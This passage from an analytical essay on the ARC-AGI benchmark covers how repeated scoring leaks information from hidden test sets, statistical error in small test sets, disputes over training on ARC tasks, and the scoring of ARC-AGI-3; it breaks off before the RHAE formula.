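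A competitor can raise their result on a hidden test by using only the scores it returns. For example, on a test with 100 yes-or-no questions, a competitor who knows nothing about the questions could submit 100 random answer sheets, each of which would get about half of them right. Reversing every answer on the sheets that score below 50 raises the average to about 54. Taking the majority answer to each question across all the sheets then produces a sheet that scores about 79. The competitor would still score about 50 on 100 new questions.

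With only 25 random sheets, the vote would score about 65, so quadrupling the number of submissions nearly doubles the gain. This agrees with a general result in *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) that the possible error on ordinary leaderboards grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

The trick would fail on ARC because random grids all score zero, so the competitor would learn nothing. ARC scores leak information only when a solver is already good enough for changes to it to affect the score.

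### How many scores a hidden set can support

Researchers call this problem adaptive data analysis. Someone asks a question about a dataset, sees the answer, and uses it to choose the next question about the same data. In a competition, each entry is a question and its score is the answer.

If all the entries are fixed before anyone sees a score, a standard formula limits the error:

```
Pr(some score is off by more than ε)  ≤  2k · exp(−2ε²n)
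```

Here k is the number of entries, n is the number of tasks, and ε is the difference between an entry's score on these tasks and its true score, the one it would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. With one entry and 100 tasks, there is at most a 5% chance that the score is off by more than 14 percentage points. With 10,000 entries, there is at most a 5% chance that any of them is off by more than 25 points. Using about 350 tasks would reduce this margin to 14 points again. A hidden set can therefore support a huge number of entries with a modest increase in either the error or the number of tasks, provided that no entry depends on an earlier score.

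The formula no longer applies once entries depend on earlier scores. If the organiser keeps returning exact scores, the number of tasks needed can grow in proportion to the number of entries. The theory's main result, from *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), is that an organiser can manage with far fewer tasks by returning less precise scores. The method borrows from differential privacy, which adds random noise to answers so that they reveal very little about any single item in the data. With this method, the number of entries that can be scored reliably grows almost exponentially with the number of tasks.

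That method takes too much computing for large problems. *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023) gives the limit for practical methods, under a standard assumption from cryptography: the data must grow roughly with the square root of the number of questions. The table shows what each case means for an organiser who goes from returning 100 scores to returning 10,000:

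| How the organiser returns scores | Tasks needed for k scores grow with | Increase from 100 to 10,000 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Entries all fixed beforehand | log k | 2 times |
| Entries depend on earlier scores, practical noisy method | √k | 10 times |
| Entries depend on earlier scores, exact scores | k | 100 times |

We cannot use these formulas to calculate how many scores could be released on ARC's 100 private tasks before the scores became unreliable. The formulas leave out constants and describe the worst case, in which a competitor does everything possible to exploit the scores.

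Real competitors differ in how much they overfit to a leaderboard. Blum and Hardt examined the submissions to one Kaggle competition and found little overfitting. In another competition, on particle physics data, a team led the live ranking but finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team had openly "played" the leaderboard, adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise the visible score.

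Organisers can limit the damage by revealing less about scores. Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. This hides small lucky gains, which were most of what the random answer sheets exploited. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a method that compares a system's result on the training data with its result on the hidden data. If the two are close, the developer learns only that, and otherwise receives the hidden-data result with noise added.

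Kaggle's usual, simpler solution is to calculate the live ranking on one test set and the final ranking on another, as *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes. Teams can tune to the first set as much as they like, but this won't help them on the second unless their systems have really improved.

### The luck of the draw

Even a solver that nobody has tuned will score higher on some sets of tasks than on others. If its true score is p, and the n tasks are a random sample, the typical error (the standard error) is:

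```
√( p · (1 − p) / n )
```

The standard error for a true score of 50% on 100 tasks is √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. About two thirds of such sets would give a score between 45% and 55%, and about one in twenty would give a score below 40% or above 60%. The 120 tasks of ARC-AGI-2 reduce the error to only 4.6 points, since halving it takes four times as many tasks. The error is smaller for scores near 0% or 100%, and is about 2.6 points for the winning 2026 score of 91.25%.

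In 2024, the top two competition scores were 55.5% and 53.5%, a difference of two tasks. That gap is very weak evidence of which system would do better on new tasks. Comparisons are somewhat more reliable than the formula implies when both systems are tested on the same tasks, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores.

Choosing the best of several entries makes luck more important. Twenty entries that each have a true score of 50% would have an average best score of about 59% if their successes were independent. Entries from one team usually solve many of the same tasks, so the gain is smaller. But a team that picks its best entry from the live ranking should expect a lower score on a fresh set, even if it has tuned nothing.

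### One private set for five years

Until 2025, ARC did not use Kaggle's two-set arrangement. In their 2024 report, Chollet and colleagues acknowledged that all four competitions since 2020 had used the same 100 private tasks for intermediate scores. They estimated that participants had received about 10,000 scores, each of which could reveal a tiny amount about the tasks. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), a paper on a different benchmark, uses ARC as its example of this kind of leak.

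The estimate may be low, since the same report counts 17,789 entries in the 2024 competition alone. Many of those may have crashed or run out of time and so received no score, but the report does not explain the difference.

Between them, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the private tasks, which Chollet and colleagues took as proof that a simple brute-force approach could reach that score. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a program that ran the entries of all 913 teams would often have more than three different answers to choose from, and would reach 49% only if it always submitted the right one. But the figure does show how much feedback could help a team that combined other people's published solvers, since the team could try different combinations and keep the ones that scored well on these 100 tasks. ARC Prize warned that such solvers were unlikely to work outside the public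 datasets, though the approach had produced what was then the highest score.

Two results suggest that five years of feedback did not inflate the private-set scores much. The organisers later ran two winning programs on the semi-private tasks, which had not been part of this feedback. The 2020 winner scored 17%, compared with about 20% on the private set. The ARChitects, who won in 2024, scored 56%, compared with 53.5% on the private set. If tuning to the private set explained much of either result, the score should have fallen sharply on the semi-private tasks. But with 100 tasks in each set, the difference between two scores has a typical error of 6 or 7 points, so inflation of several points could have gone unnoticed.

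From 2025 on, the organisers used separate sets for live feedback and final results. In the ARC-AGI-2 competition, teams see their semi-private score after each submission, but the private score stays hidden until the competition has closed and they have published their code. The 2025 competition received 15,154 entries, and Faisal reports 98,208 for the two competitions of 2026. The semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 has therefore probably returned more scores in two years than the old private set did in five. This makes the live ranking less trustworthy but has little effect on the private results that decide the prizes.

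### When a gap is not overfitting

A system that does much better on public tasks than on hidden ones looks overfit, as if its developer had prepared it for the public tasks in particular. ARC-AGI-1 produced some large gaps:

| System | Public evaluation set | Semi-private set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2020 competition | 39% | 17% | 22 |
| Akyürek and colleagues, 2024 | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15.3 |
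| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 7 |
| Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 |
| Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | −1 |

The 22-point gap is far too large to be sampling error. It also cannot come from web data, because the program searches through handwritten grid operations and did not train on the web. Its author could have fitted those operations to the public tasks, but the public tasks may also be easier. ARC Prize suspected they were easier when it published most of these figures in 2024. It listed small samples, contamination, overfitting and uncalibrated difficulty as possible causes, and did not know which mattered most.

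The public tasks could be easier than the hidden ones even though Greenblatt's system did equally well on both sets, because a difference in difficulty affects some solvers more than others. Suppose 60% of the public tasks are easy, compared with 30% of the hidden ones. A solver that gets 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones will score 40% on the public set and 25% on the hidden set. Another solver, which gets 42% of both kinds, will score 42% on each set. Only the first has a gap, of 15 points, though neither has prepared for the public tasks. A brute-force search is likely to resemble the first solver, because it can find short combinations of operations but soon runs out of time on longer ones.

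To tell the two explanations apart, we need test-takers who cannot have overfit, such as people new to ARC. ARC-AGI-1 had no comparable human results on its hidden tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues divided the tasks so that people's average accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the three sets. They put newly written tasks mainly into the hidden sets and left already-public tasks in the public set. The sets are about equally hard for people, but a model that has seen the older tasks online may still find the public set easier, which the organisers would want to detect.

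*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a system that scored 76.11% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. Part of the difference may be a real loss on unfamiliar tasks. But OpenAI's zero-retention mode, which helped keep the tasks secret, also disabled the model's tool calls and may have lowered the score. The official run also coincided with technical failures at OpenAI. Sampling error alone could also explain the difference, since it is typically between 5 and 6 points for two sets of 120 tasks at this score level.

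### The current testing policy

ARC Prize accepts a new score from an outside submission only if the public and semi-private results are close enough. The permitted difference depends on the version:

| Version | Permitted difference | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 10 percentage points | Public score higher |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 percentage points | About equal |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 15 percentage points | Semi-private score higher |

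The three-point limit for ARC-AGI-2 looks too narrow. If its sets were random samples from the same pool of tasks, a system with a true score of 50% would exceed the limit by chance nearly two thirds of the time. The organisers matched the sets for difficulty, so the real figure should be lower, but probably not low enough to make a larger gap a reliable sign of overfitting. Land's gap of 3.2 points was just over the limit, but ARC Prize verified the result and placed it at the top of its leaderboard.

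Comparing public and semi-private scores also cannot detect every kind of leak. If a model had seen both sets of tasks, its two scores would match, so a small gap is necessary for a score to count but not sufficient. ARC Prize therefore treats a gap that narrows over the years as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked.

Each published score comes from a single run, not an average of several. This saves money and exposes the tasks less often, but a model whose answers vary between runs may score above or below its average. The $10,000 cap on each run does not seem to be absolute. ARC Prize lists the cost of GPT-6 Astra's semi-private result on ARC-AGI-3 as $26,000, so it has either made exceptions or counts the cost of a run differently.

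Several rules limit how much companies can learn from being tested. ARC Prize tells them not to use its evaluations as a development tool or expect repeated rounds of feedback. It tests commercial models only from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, reasoning that paying customers push such companies to build models that work well in general. For outside submissions, it inspects the code for anything that records tasks or contacts unknown services. It also rejects most submissions, partly to limit how often anyone runs a system on the hidden tasks.

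Since these measures only slow the leakage, ARC Prize also plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. More than five years passed between the first version and the second, but only one between the second and the third. ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027. The paper on *ARC-AGI-3* adds that hidden tasks must now differ in kind from the public ones, so that training on imitations of the public tasks helps less.

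If ARC Prize suspects that someone has targeted the hidden tasks or manipulated a result, it investigates, and its board recommends what to do with advice from an academic panel. ARC Prize can remove the score, announce the removal publicly, and bar the offender from future tests, permanently if necessary.

### Tests that outsiders cannot inspect

Outsiders have to trust the organisers because they cannot check whether a hidden task is ambiguous, whether its official answer is right, or whether the hidden sets are as hard as the public one. While preparing ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues found wrong cells in a handful of demonstration pairs, though these did not stop people from solving the tasks. Anyone can find such errors in public tasks. A wrong official answer to one of 120 hidden tasks would lower the score of every system that solved it correctly by 0.8 percentage points, and outsiders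 could not identify the cause.

ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies whose models it tests, which may also worry outsiders. Under its policy, donors get no access to the hidden tasks and no influence over what ARC Prize tests or when it publishes. It discloses these donations, and staff and board members with a personal interest in a company must stay out of decisions about it.

ARC Prize says people should trust it because it is a nonprofit, it invites others to reproduce its results, and an independent panel oversees its methods. The panel members are Melanie Mitchell; Todd Gureckis, who co-wrote the H-ARC study of human performance; and Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University. ARC Prize also publishes its testing software and the models' answers to public tasks.

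This reply covers the methods better than the hidden results. Outsiders can repeat a test on the public tasks, but those are the tasks models are most likely to have seen. The panel reviews the general policy and does not check individual scores.

The competition offers stronger evidence because winners must publish their programs. Anyone can write new tasks and run a winning program on them without access to the private set. Outsiders can also pay to test a commercial model this way, but the company may change or withdraw the model after the official test. ARC Prize could also publish a hidden set once it stops using it. Others could then check the old scores, but those tasks could not be used as a hidden test again.

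## What training on ARC tasks does to scores

Even when the evaluation tasks are secret, a system can learn from other ARC material. Developers can train it on the public training set or on generated imitations of the tasks, or let it adapt to each task's demonstration pairs during the test. A language model may also have absorbed ARC material from the web. Chollet's rules forbid none of this as long as the material does not include the evaluation tasks. The evidence on how much each kind of exposure adds to a score is uneven.

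### The public tasks and the o3 dispute

In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). GPT-4o had reached only 5% that year. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the public training set, which would be about 300 tasks, and gave no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so the result did not show how much the ARC data contributed.

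Training o3 on 300 ARC tasks was not cheating under Chollet's rules, though some critics called it that, because the training set exists to be trained on and the score came from other tasks. Mitchell's stricter view, that machines should practise only the concepts a test requires, would count against o3's training, but also against nearly every competition entry. A more reasonable complaint is that ARC Prize presented the jump in scores from GPT-4o to o3 as a breakthrough in adapting to new tasks without knowing how much of it came from practice on ARC.

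The preview scored 82.8% and 91.5% on the public evaluation tasks at the two settings, seven and four points more than on the semi-private ones. The answers to the public tasks are on the web, so a model that relied mainly on remembered answers would probably have shown a larger gap. (The same page also explains the doubtful cost figure of $200 per task. ARC Prize had used the prices of another model, o1-pro, and has since recalculated the cost as $26.)

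OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model. According to the ARC-AGI-2 paper by Chollet and colleagues, it scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium reasoning setting. The 23-point difference can't simply be attributed to the ARC training, because the two models may have differed in many ways, including how long they reasoned about each task, so the later test did not settle the dispute.

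*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports a smaller experiment that isolates the effect better. It took the model released by NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, and trained it further on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks. The model's average score on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 rose from 28.96% to 31.72%, or about three more tasks out of 120. Identical runs of this model typically vary by 1.94 points, so the gain is probably real but small. The model had already been trained on millions of artificial puzzles, so real tasks might help a less prepared model more.

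### Generated imitations

NVARC, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, relied on those artificial puzzles for its own method. It scored 24.03% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. The ARChitects came second with 16.53% and MindsAI third with 12.64%.

According to NVIDIA, the NVARC team divided puzzle-making into stages, broke puzzles down into concepts and used progressively stronger open models to produce new puzzles. This method could produce puzzles with new rules, whereas Hodel's generators only vary the grids of existing tasks. Including altered copies, the team had 3.26 million training samples. It trained a language model of at most four billion parameters on these samples, Hodel's examples and two small collections of ARC-like tasks, then trained the model again on each task during the test.

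NVIDIA adds that the final models only needed to "recognize and adapt patterns" rather than carry out a full search for a program. This is close to what Chollet wanted to prevent, since the team did much of the work before the test, on as many tasks as its computing budget allowed. Even so, the system failed three quarters of the private tasks.

In their 2025 competition report, Chollet and colleagues write that NVARC built on the ARChitects' winning entry of 2024, which scored 2.5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. NVARC also used a newer language model, so the improvement had at least two causes, and it is hard to say how much of the 24.03% came from the artificial puzzles.

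*Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) compares two sets of artificial data while keeping the network and the training schedule the same. One set came from Hodel's generators for the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The other contained new variants of the 1,000 training tasks of ARC-AGI-2:

| Artificial training data based on | Right with one answer | Right with two answers | Right answer among 1,000 candidates |
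|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 training tasks | 23.89% | 28.47% | 46.39% |
| ARC-AGI-2 training tasks | 30.69% | 35.97% | 45.97% |

With two answers allowed, the better-matched data added 7.5 points. The network became better at ranking the right answer near the top, but it did not find the right answer to more tasks, since the last column hardly changed. Practice on similar tasks apparently taught it which of several possible answers an ARC author was likely to have in mind, knowledge that first-time human test-takers lack. The second set also covered more rules, which could explain part of the gain.

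Training on more imitation tasks does not always help. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes a program that combined operations into 12,000 rules and generated 95,993 tasks from them. The program accepted only rules that behaved differently from one another on a fixed set of test grids, and it rejected tasks that any of 12 simple shortcuts could solve. When the researchers trained NVARC's model on these tasks together with the real ones, it scored 28.61%, about three points less than with the real tasks alone. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the added tasks helped.

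The generated tasks did not look much like ARC. The output grid had the same shape as the input in 10.2% of their pairs, compared with 69.8% in the public evaluation set, and every input contained exactly six colours. This gives some support to Chollet's hope that ARC would be hard to imitate in bulk. A generator can produce endless distinct rules without producing the kind that people think of. NVARC's success suggests that language models come closer to producing that kind, because they have learned from what people write.

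### Training during the test

Test-time training may sound like training on the answers, but it uses only the demonstration pairs, which every test-taker is supposed to learn from. The procedure, as *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* and *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describe it, has roughly these steps:

1. The software turns the demonstrations into practice questions. It hides the output of one pair and asks the model to produce it from the others. The mirror task, which has two demonstrations, gives two such questions.
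2. It makes many altered copies of each question by rotating, reflecting or recolouring all the grids in the same way. After a quarter turn, the mirror task becomes a task about flipping grids from top to bottom.
3. It trains the model on these copies, usually by adjusting a small number of added weights while the original ones stay fixed (a technique called LoRA).
4. The model answers the real test input, again in several altered versions, and the software reverses the alterations.
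5. The software ranks the candidate answers by how probable the model finds each of them across the versions, and submits the best two. For the next task it starts again from the original weights.

A model that has already been trained on a million mirror images can solve the mirror task without test-time training. Test-time training is more useful when the rule is unfamiliar, because the model can move towards it in small steps. Chollet and colleagues credit the method with the top scores of both 2024 and 2025. But the winning systems had also been trained on artificial tasks beforehand, so their scores do not show how much each kind of training contributed.

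In August 2025, ARC Prize published *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an analysis of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). This network of 27 million parameters had attracted attention that year for its high ARC scores. Its developers attributed the results to a design loosely inspired by the brain, with one part working slowly and another fast. HRM scored 32% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on those of ARC-AGI-2, which was impressive for such a small network. But an ordinary network of about the same size scored within a few points of HRM, so the design mattered little. The scores depended more on repeatedly feeding the network's answer back to it for improvement.

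HRM gives each task a label and learns from the task's demonstration pairs what to do for that label. It therefore cannot attempt a task until it has trained on its pairs, whereas a language model reads the demonstrations and then answers. HRM's developers had trained it on the pairs of the evaluation tasks together with many other ARC tasks. ARC Prize trained it only on the demonstration pairs of the 400 public evaluation tasks. The score on those tasks fell from about 41% to 31%, so HRM kept roughly three quarters of its performance without practicing on separate training tasks. But it still learned 400 tasks at once, and could have used what it learned from one evaluation task on another.

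### Learning from one task alone

For each task, CompressARC, a system by Liao and Gu, starts a new network with random weights and trains it only on that task, so the network gets no practice on other tasks. The network has only 76,000 parameters and takes about 20 minutes per task on one consumer graphics card. In their 2025 report, Chollet and colleagues give its score as 20% on the evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

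CompressARC looks for the shortest description of the task's grids. In the mirror task, for example, listing the inputs and stating that each output is the mirror image of its input takes less space than listing every cell of every grid. CompressARC expresses such regularities in the weights of its network. It adjusts the weights until the description is short and still reproduces the demonstrations, then uses the same description to fill in the missing output.

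CompressARC has priors, though no experience of other tasks. Liao and Gu built its network to treat rotated, reflected or recoloured versions of a grid alike, so it doesn't have to learn to do this. *AlexNot*, a system without neural networks, has more priors built in. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes how it searches for short programs using handwritten detectors for Core Knowledge. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds of processor time per task. Its developers could look at those tasks while writing it, so this is weaker evidence than a score on hidden tasks would be. Combined with NVARC's system, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard.

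Several other small systems learn from ARC tasks and nothing else. Hu (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, treats grids as pictures and trains an image network on ARC data before adapting it to each test task. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trains a small network from scratch on the public training tasks and the demonstrations of the evaluation tasks together. The table arranges some of these systems by how much other material they learn from:

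| System | What it learns from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Only the task it is solving | 20% | 4% |
| HRM | ARC tasks, including the demonstrations of the test tasks | 32% | 2% |
| Vakde's network | ARC tasks, including the demonstrations of the test tasks | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | ARC tasks, including the demonstrations of the test tasks | 45% | 8% |
| ARChitects, 2024 | Text, ARC tasks, imitations and each test task | 56% | 2.5% |
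| NVARC, 2025 | Text, ARC tasks, millions of imitations and each test task | | 24.03% |

Comparisons between these scores are rough, because some are for public tasks and others for hidden ones, and the systems differ in much besides their training data. Training on other ARC tasks seems to raise scores on ARC-AGI-1 by up to 25 points. On ARC-AGI-2, it helps very little without both a pretrained language model and a large number of imitation ARC tasks. Even the ARChitects' 2024 system, a language model with plenty of ARC practice, scored very low on ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that the practice had prepared it only for ARC-AGI-1.

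### ARC in pretraining data

Developers may have unintentionally trained large commercial models on ARC data. The clearest evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, in the test by Chollet and colleagues mentioned earlier, called the digit 3 green and 6 magenta, ARC's usual colours for them, although the prompt named no colours.

This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the colour numbering is specific to ARC. In the standard colour codes for computer terminals, for instance, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. The model must have matched the grids of digits to ARC tasks and retrieved the colours people usually use to display them.

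We can infer less about the score from this evidence. Many papers, websites and programs give the colours, and knowing that 3 is green does not help anyone find a rule. Knowing the colours would matter only as a sign that the model had learned other things from the same material, such as which transformations are common. One could test this by giving a model the same hidden tasks in an unfamiliar notation, such as letters in place of digits. If its score dropped, recognising ARC must have been helping it. If the score stayed the same, the model could still be recognising familiar rules, because a rule such as mirroring is the same in any notation.

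### Overfitting to tasks nobody has seen

Chollet and colleagues argue that hidden test sets no longer reliably expose overfitting, in which a system learns the details of its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. Reasoning models can now adapt to tasks somewhat different from those they know, provided they have enough knowledge of the general area. If a benchmark's public and hidden tasks come from the same pool, a model trained on a great deal of public material will be able to adapt to all the hidden tasks. It can then score highly without being able to handle tasks that differ much more from its training data.

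Chollet and colleagues say this is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether intentionally or not, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell how large the effect is.

Calling this overfitting stretches the word's usual meaning, since the model does well on tasks it has never seen. The word fits if "new data" means tasks from outside the pool. Comparing public and hidden scores cannot detect the problem, because both sets of tasks come from the same pool, and a model that has mastered it will do equally well on both. Detecting it requires comparing the model's scores on two different pools.

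The move from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 allowed such a comparison. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported these scores on the semi-private tasks of both versions:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARChitects, 2024 | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3, released version (medium) | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o4-mini (medium) | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| o1-pro (low) | 23.3% | 0.9% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 (8K) | 21.2% | 0.9% |
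| Winner of the 2020 competition | 17.0% | 1.6% |

Scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 are considered too low to be meaningful, so every system in the table essentially failed. People average roughly 60% on the evaluation tasks of both versions. The human studies differed in recruitment and pay, but a drop as large as the systems' would still have been obvious.

Overfitting may not be the only reason scores fell. The 2020 winner, in the last row, did not learn from data at all, yet its score fell about as steeply as the others. ARC-AGI-2's designers had deliberately left out tasks that the 2020 entries could solve, and they made the new tasks more complex. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* finds that current methods struggle when a task requires combining more than two or three steps, because the number of possible programs grows too fast. A system could therefore fail on ARC-AGI-2 because its practice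 had not prepared it or because it could not handle longer rules.

The same survey compares seven systems that attempted both versions, and all of them did worse on the second. Land's system, which uses commercial models, had the smallest drop, losing 23% of its ARC-AGI-1 score. MindsAI's, which trains specifically for ARC, had the largest, at 77%. The difference fits the idea that specialised practice transfers badly, but it may have little to do with specialisation, because the figure for MindsAI matches its results from 2024 and 2025, while Land's system is newer and uses much stronger models.

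### How quickly the scores recovered

Commercial models at first scored near zero on ARC-AGI-2, but by the end of 2025 Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, and 54% with a harness from the company Poetiq that had the model check and revise its answers. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq then reached 75% on the public tasks with GPT-5.2.

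Two months later, Imbue (2026), an AI company, ran three models with the same harness and prompts, presumably on the public tasks. The harness raised the open model Kimi K2.5's score from 12.1% to 34.0% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34.0% to 61.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95% with it. Since the software was the same each time, most of the difference between Kimi K2.5's 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95% must come from the models' own abilities.

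Supporters of the overfitting argument can point out that ARC-AGI-2's public tasks had been online since March 2025, so each new generation of models had more opportunity to learn them. But the same models were also improving at mathematics and programming, where a few hundred grid puzzles would be no help. Overfitting and general improvement would produce much the same recovery in scores.

Some evidence suggests that exposure to ARC is not enough on its own to produce high scores. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* cites official scores for the open model Qwen3.8-27B, which solved 22.8% of the semi-private tasks at its low reasoning setting and 42.4% at a very high one. Both scores come from the same weights, and therefore from the same exposure to ARC, so the model solved nearly twice as many tasks by reasoning for longer. ARC material may still have played a part, since a model may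 need familiar concepts to reason with, but remembering alone would not require so much extra reasoning.

To measure the effect of exposure directly, researchers need new tasks that are as hard as the public ones. *Continual-ARC* (2026) takes a step toward this with a private set of 50 rules. AI agents wrote the candidate rules, aiming to make them similar to those in ARC-AGI-2, and the researchers tested models on these and on public ARC tasks in the same way. However, one part of the public comparison has only 26 answers per model, so a single answer can change the result by up to four percentage points. Detecting a modest advantage from exposure would take hundreds of tasks, and people would also have to try them to confirm that both sets are equally hard.

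### The results of December 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation released the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Faisal reports that four teams passed the organisers' target of 85% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs was second. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

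The Foundation had partly expected this. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that reaching the target accuracy was now mainly a matter of engineering, but that doing so efficiently still needed new scientific ideas. The second part of that forecast was less accurate, since the winning programs ran without internet access and within the competition's limits on hardware and time.

Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation but does not describe how Chen or the other three teams trained their systems, so it is unclear how much training on ARC-like tasks went into the 91.25% score. Two other entries from the same competition show what such training can involve.

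Frieder's system, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, started from the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The model was too large for the competition's hardware, so Frieder removed parts of it, stored the rest at lower precision and trained it to recover what it had lost. The software also recorded the agents at work. For one submission, Frieder trained the weights further on such records by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to success. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices, and found no single decisive component.

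*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports a score of 56.67% with the same base model on the same kind of hardware. Both teams started with the same pretraining, so the 30-point difference between their entries must come from what each did with the model, though not necessarily from practice on ARC. In another of the paper's experiments, fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B on 1,036 of its own correct solutions to ARC tasks and improving the procedure for using it raised its score from 26.81% to 44.03%. Most of the gain came from the procedure. The unmodified model had scored almost as much, 42.4%, when ARC Prize ran it without the competition's twelve-hour limit, so in this case ARC training mostly helped the team use an existing ability within that limit.

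According to Faisal, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the 2026 public leaderboard. That is more than NVARC's much larger model scored the year before, but far less than systems built on large language models. Broad pretraining seems to matter a great deal, and it is also the part of training where outsiders know least about a model's exposure to ARC.

### What a high score shows after practice

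The winning teams did not know the private tasks, so the 91.25% score satisfies the rule Chollet cared about most. Some would consider this sufficient. A person who has solved thousands of crosswords still has to solve tomorrow's rather than remember it. Similarly, a system that has practised mirror images, counting and many other transformations must still work out from about three demonstrations which of them a new task combines, and get every cell right within two answers. NVARC practised on millions of imitation tasks and scored 24.03%, so practice on that scale did not make the tasks easy.

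By Chollet's formula for intelligence, a winning score is less impressive if the hidden rules are close to rules in the practice material. The winning system then resembles system B in the earlier example, which started with most of the solution. Similarly, we would not rely on the crossword solver's skill at crosswords to measure how quickly they could learn something else.

After o3's result, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) made the related criticism that ARC tasks never require a solver to explore, because each has one correct answer and supplies all the information needed to find it. The paper also points out that some tasks use the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, which are missing from Chollet's list of Core Knowledge. A developer who studies the public tasks will learn to expect these operations, unlike someone who knows only the list.

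These answers conflict less than they seem to. The winning systems can solve unseen tasks of the ARC-AGI-2 kind, and earlier practice doesn't change that. But the private score is only weak evidence that they acquired a general ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. One reason for caution is that the ARChitects' 2024 program solved more than half of one hidden set and almost none of the next. The winners of 2026 have published their programs, so anyone can now write tasks of a different kind, check that people without practice can solve them, and test the programs on them.

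## Counting actions instead of attempts in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-2 recorded whether the winning programs' answers were right, but not how quickly the programs learned each rule. Chollet had criticised this kind of score in 2019 because, with three attempts allowed, a solver that would have succeeded on the fourth gets the same zero as one that never came close. He wanted instead to score test-takers by how much feedback they needed before they could solve a task reliably.

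Suppose three solvers work on the mirror task. The first needs one correction, the second needs five, and the third needs 200. Under the 2019 rule, only the first passes. Chollet's proposal would also show that the second learned far faster than the third.

ARC Prize never scored the grid tasks this way. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer, because it counts the actions a test-taker needs to complete an unfamiliar game, and each action provides some feedback. However, *ARC-AGI-3* credits its formula to a different source, a robot navigation measure that combines whether the robot arrives with how direct its route was.

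### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game, which the Foundation calls an environment, appears on a 64x64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player has up to seven controls: five keys, an undo key, and clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes do not help. Players know which controls are available, but not what they do or what the goal is. The prompt for AI models begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

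In an invented game, simpler than the real ones, the screen shows a small blue square, some grey walls, a yellow patch, and two hollow frames, one blue and one yellow. The player presses a few keys and finds that each moves the square in a different direction. The player tries the blue frame first, since the colours match, but nothing happens. The square turns yellow when it crosses the yellow patch, and the level ends when it enters the yellow frame. The player now has a theory about the goal and can test it on the next level, which has a different layout and perhaps a new kind of object.

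Earlier versions of ARC supplied all the information a solver needed and made clear what to produce. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to find the information and work out the goal. This partly answers the criticism that ARC tasks never require exploration.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is deliberately easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers aimed for levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 tries, but accepted higher odds on opening levels. Random play wins the first level of the public game ls20 once in 355 tries.

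### From action counts to a score

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For each level, it compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline:

```
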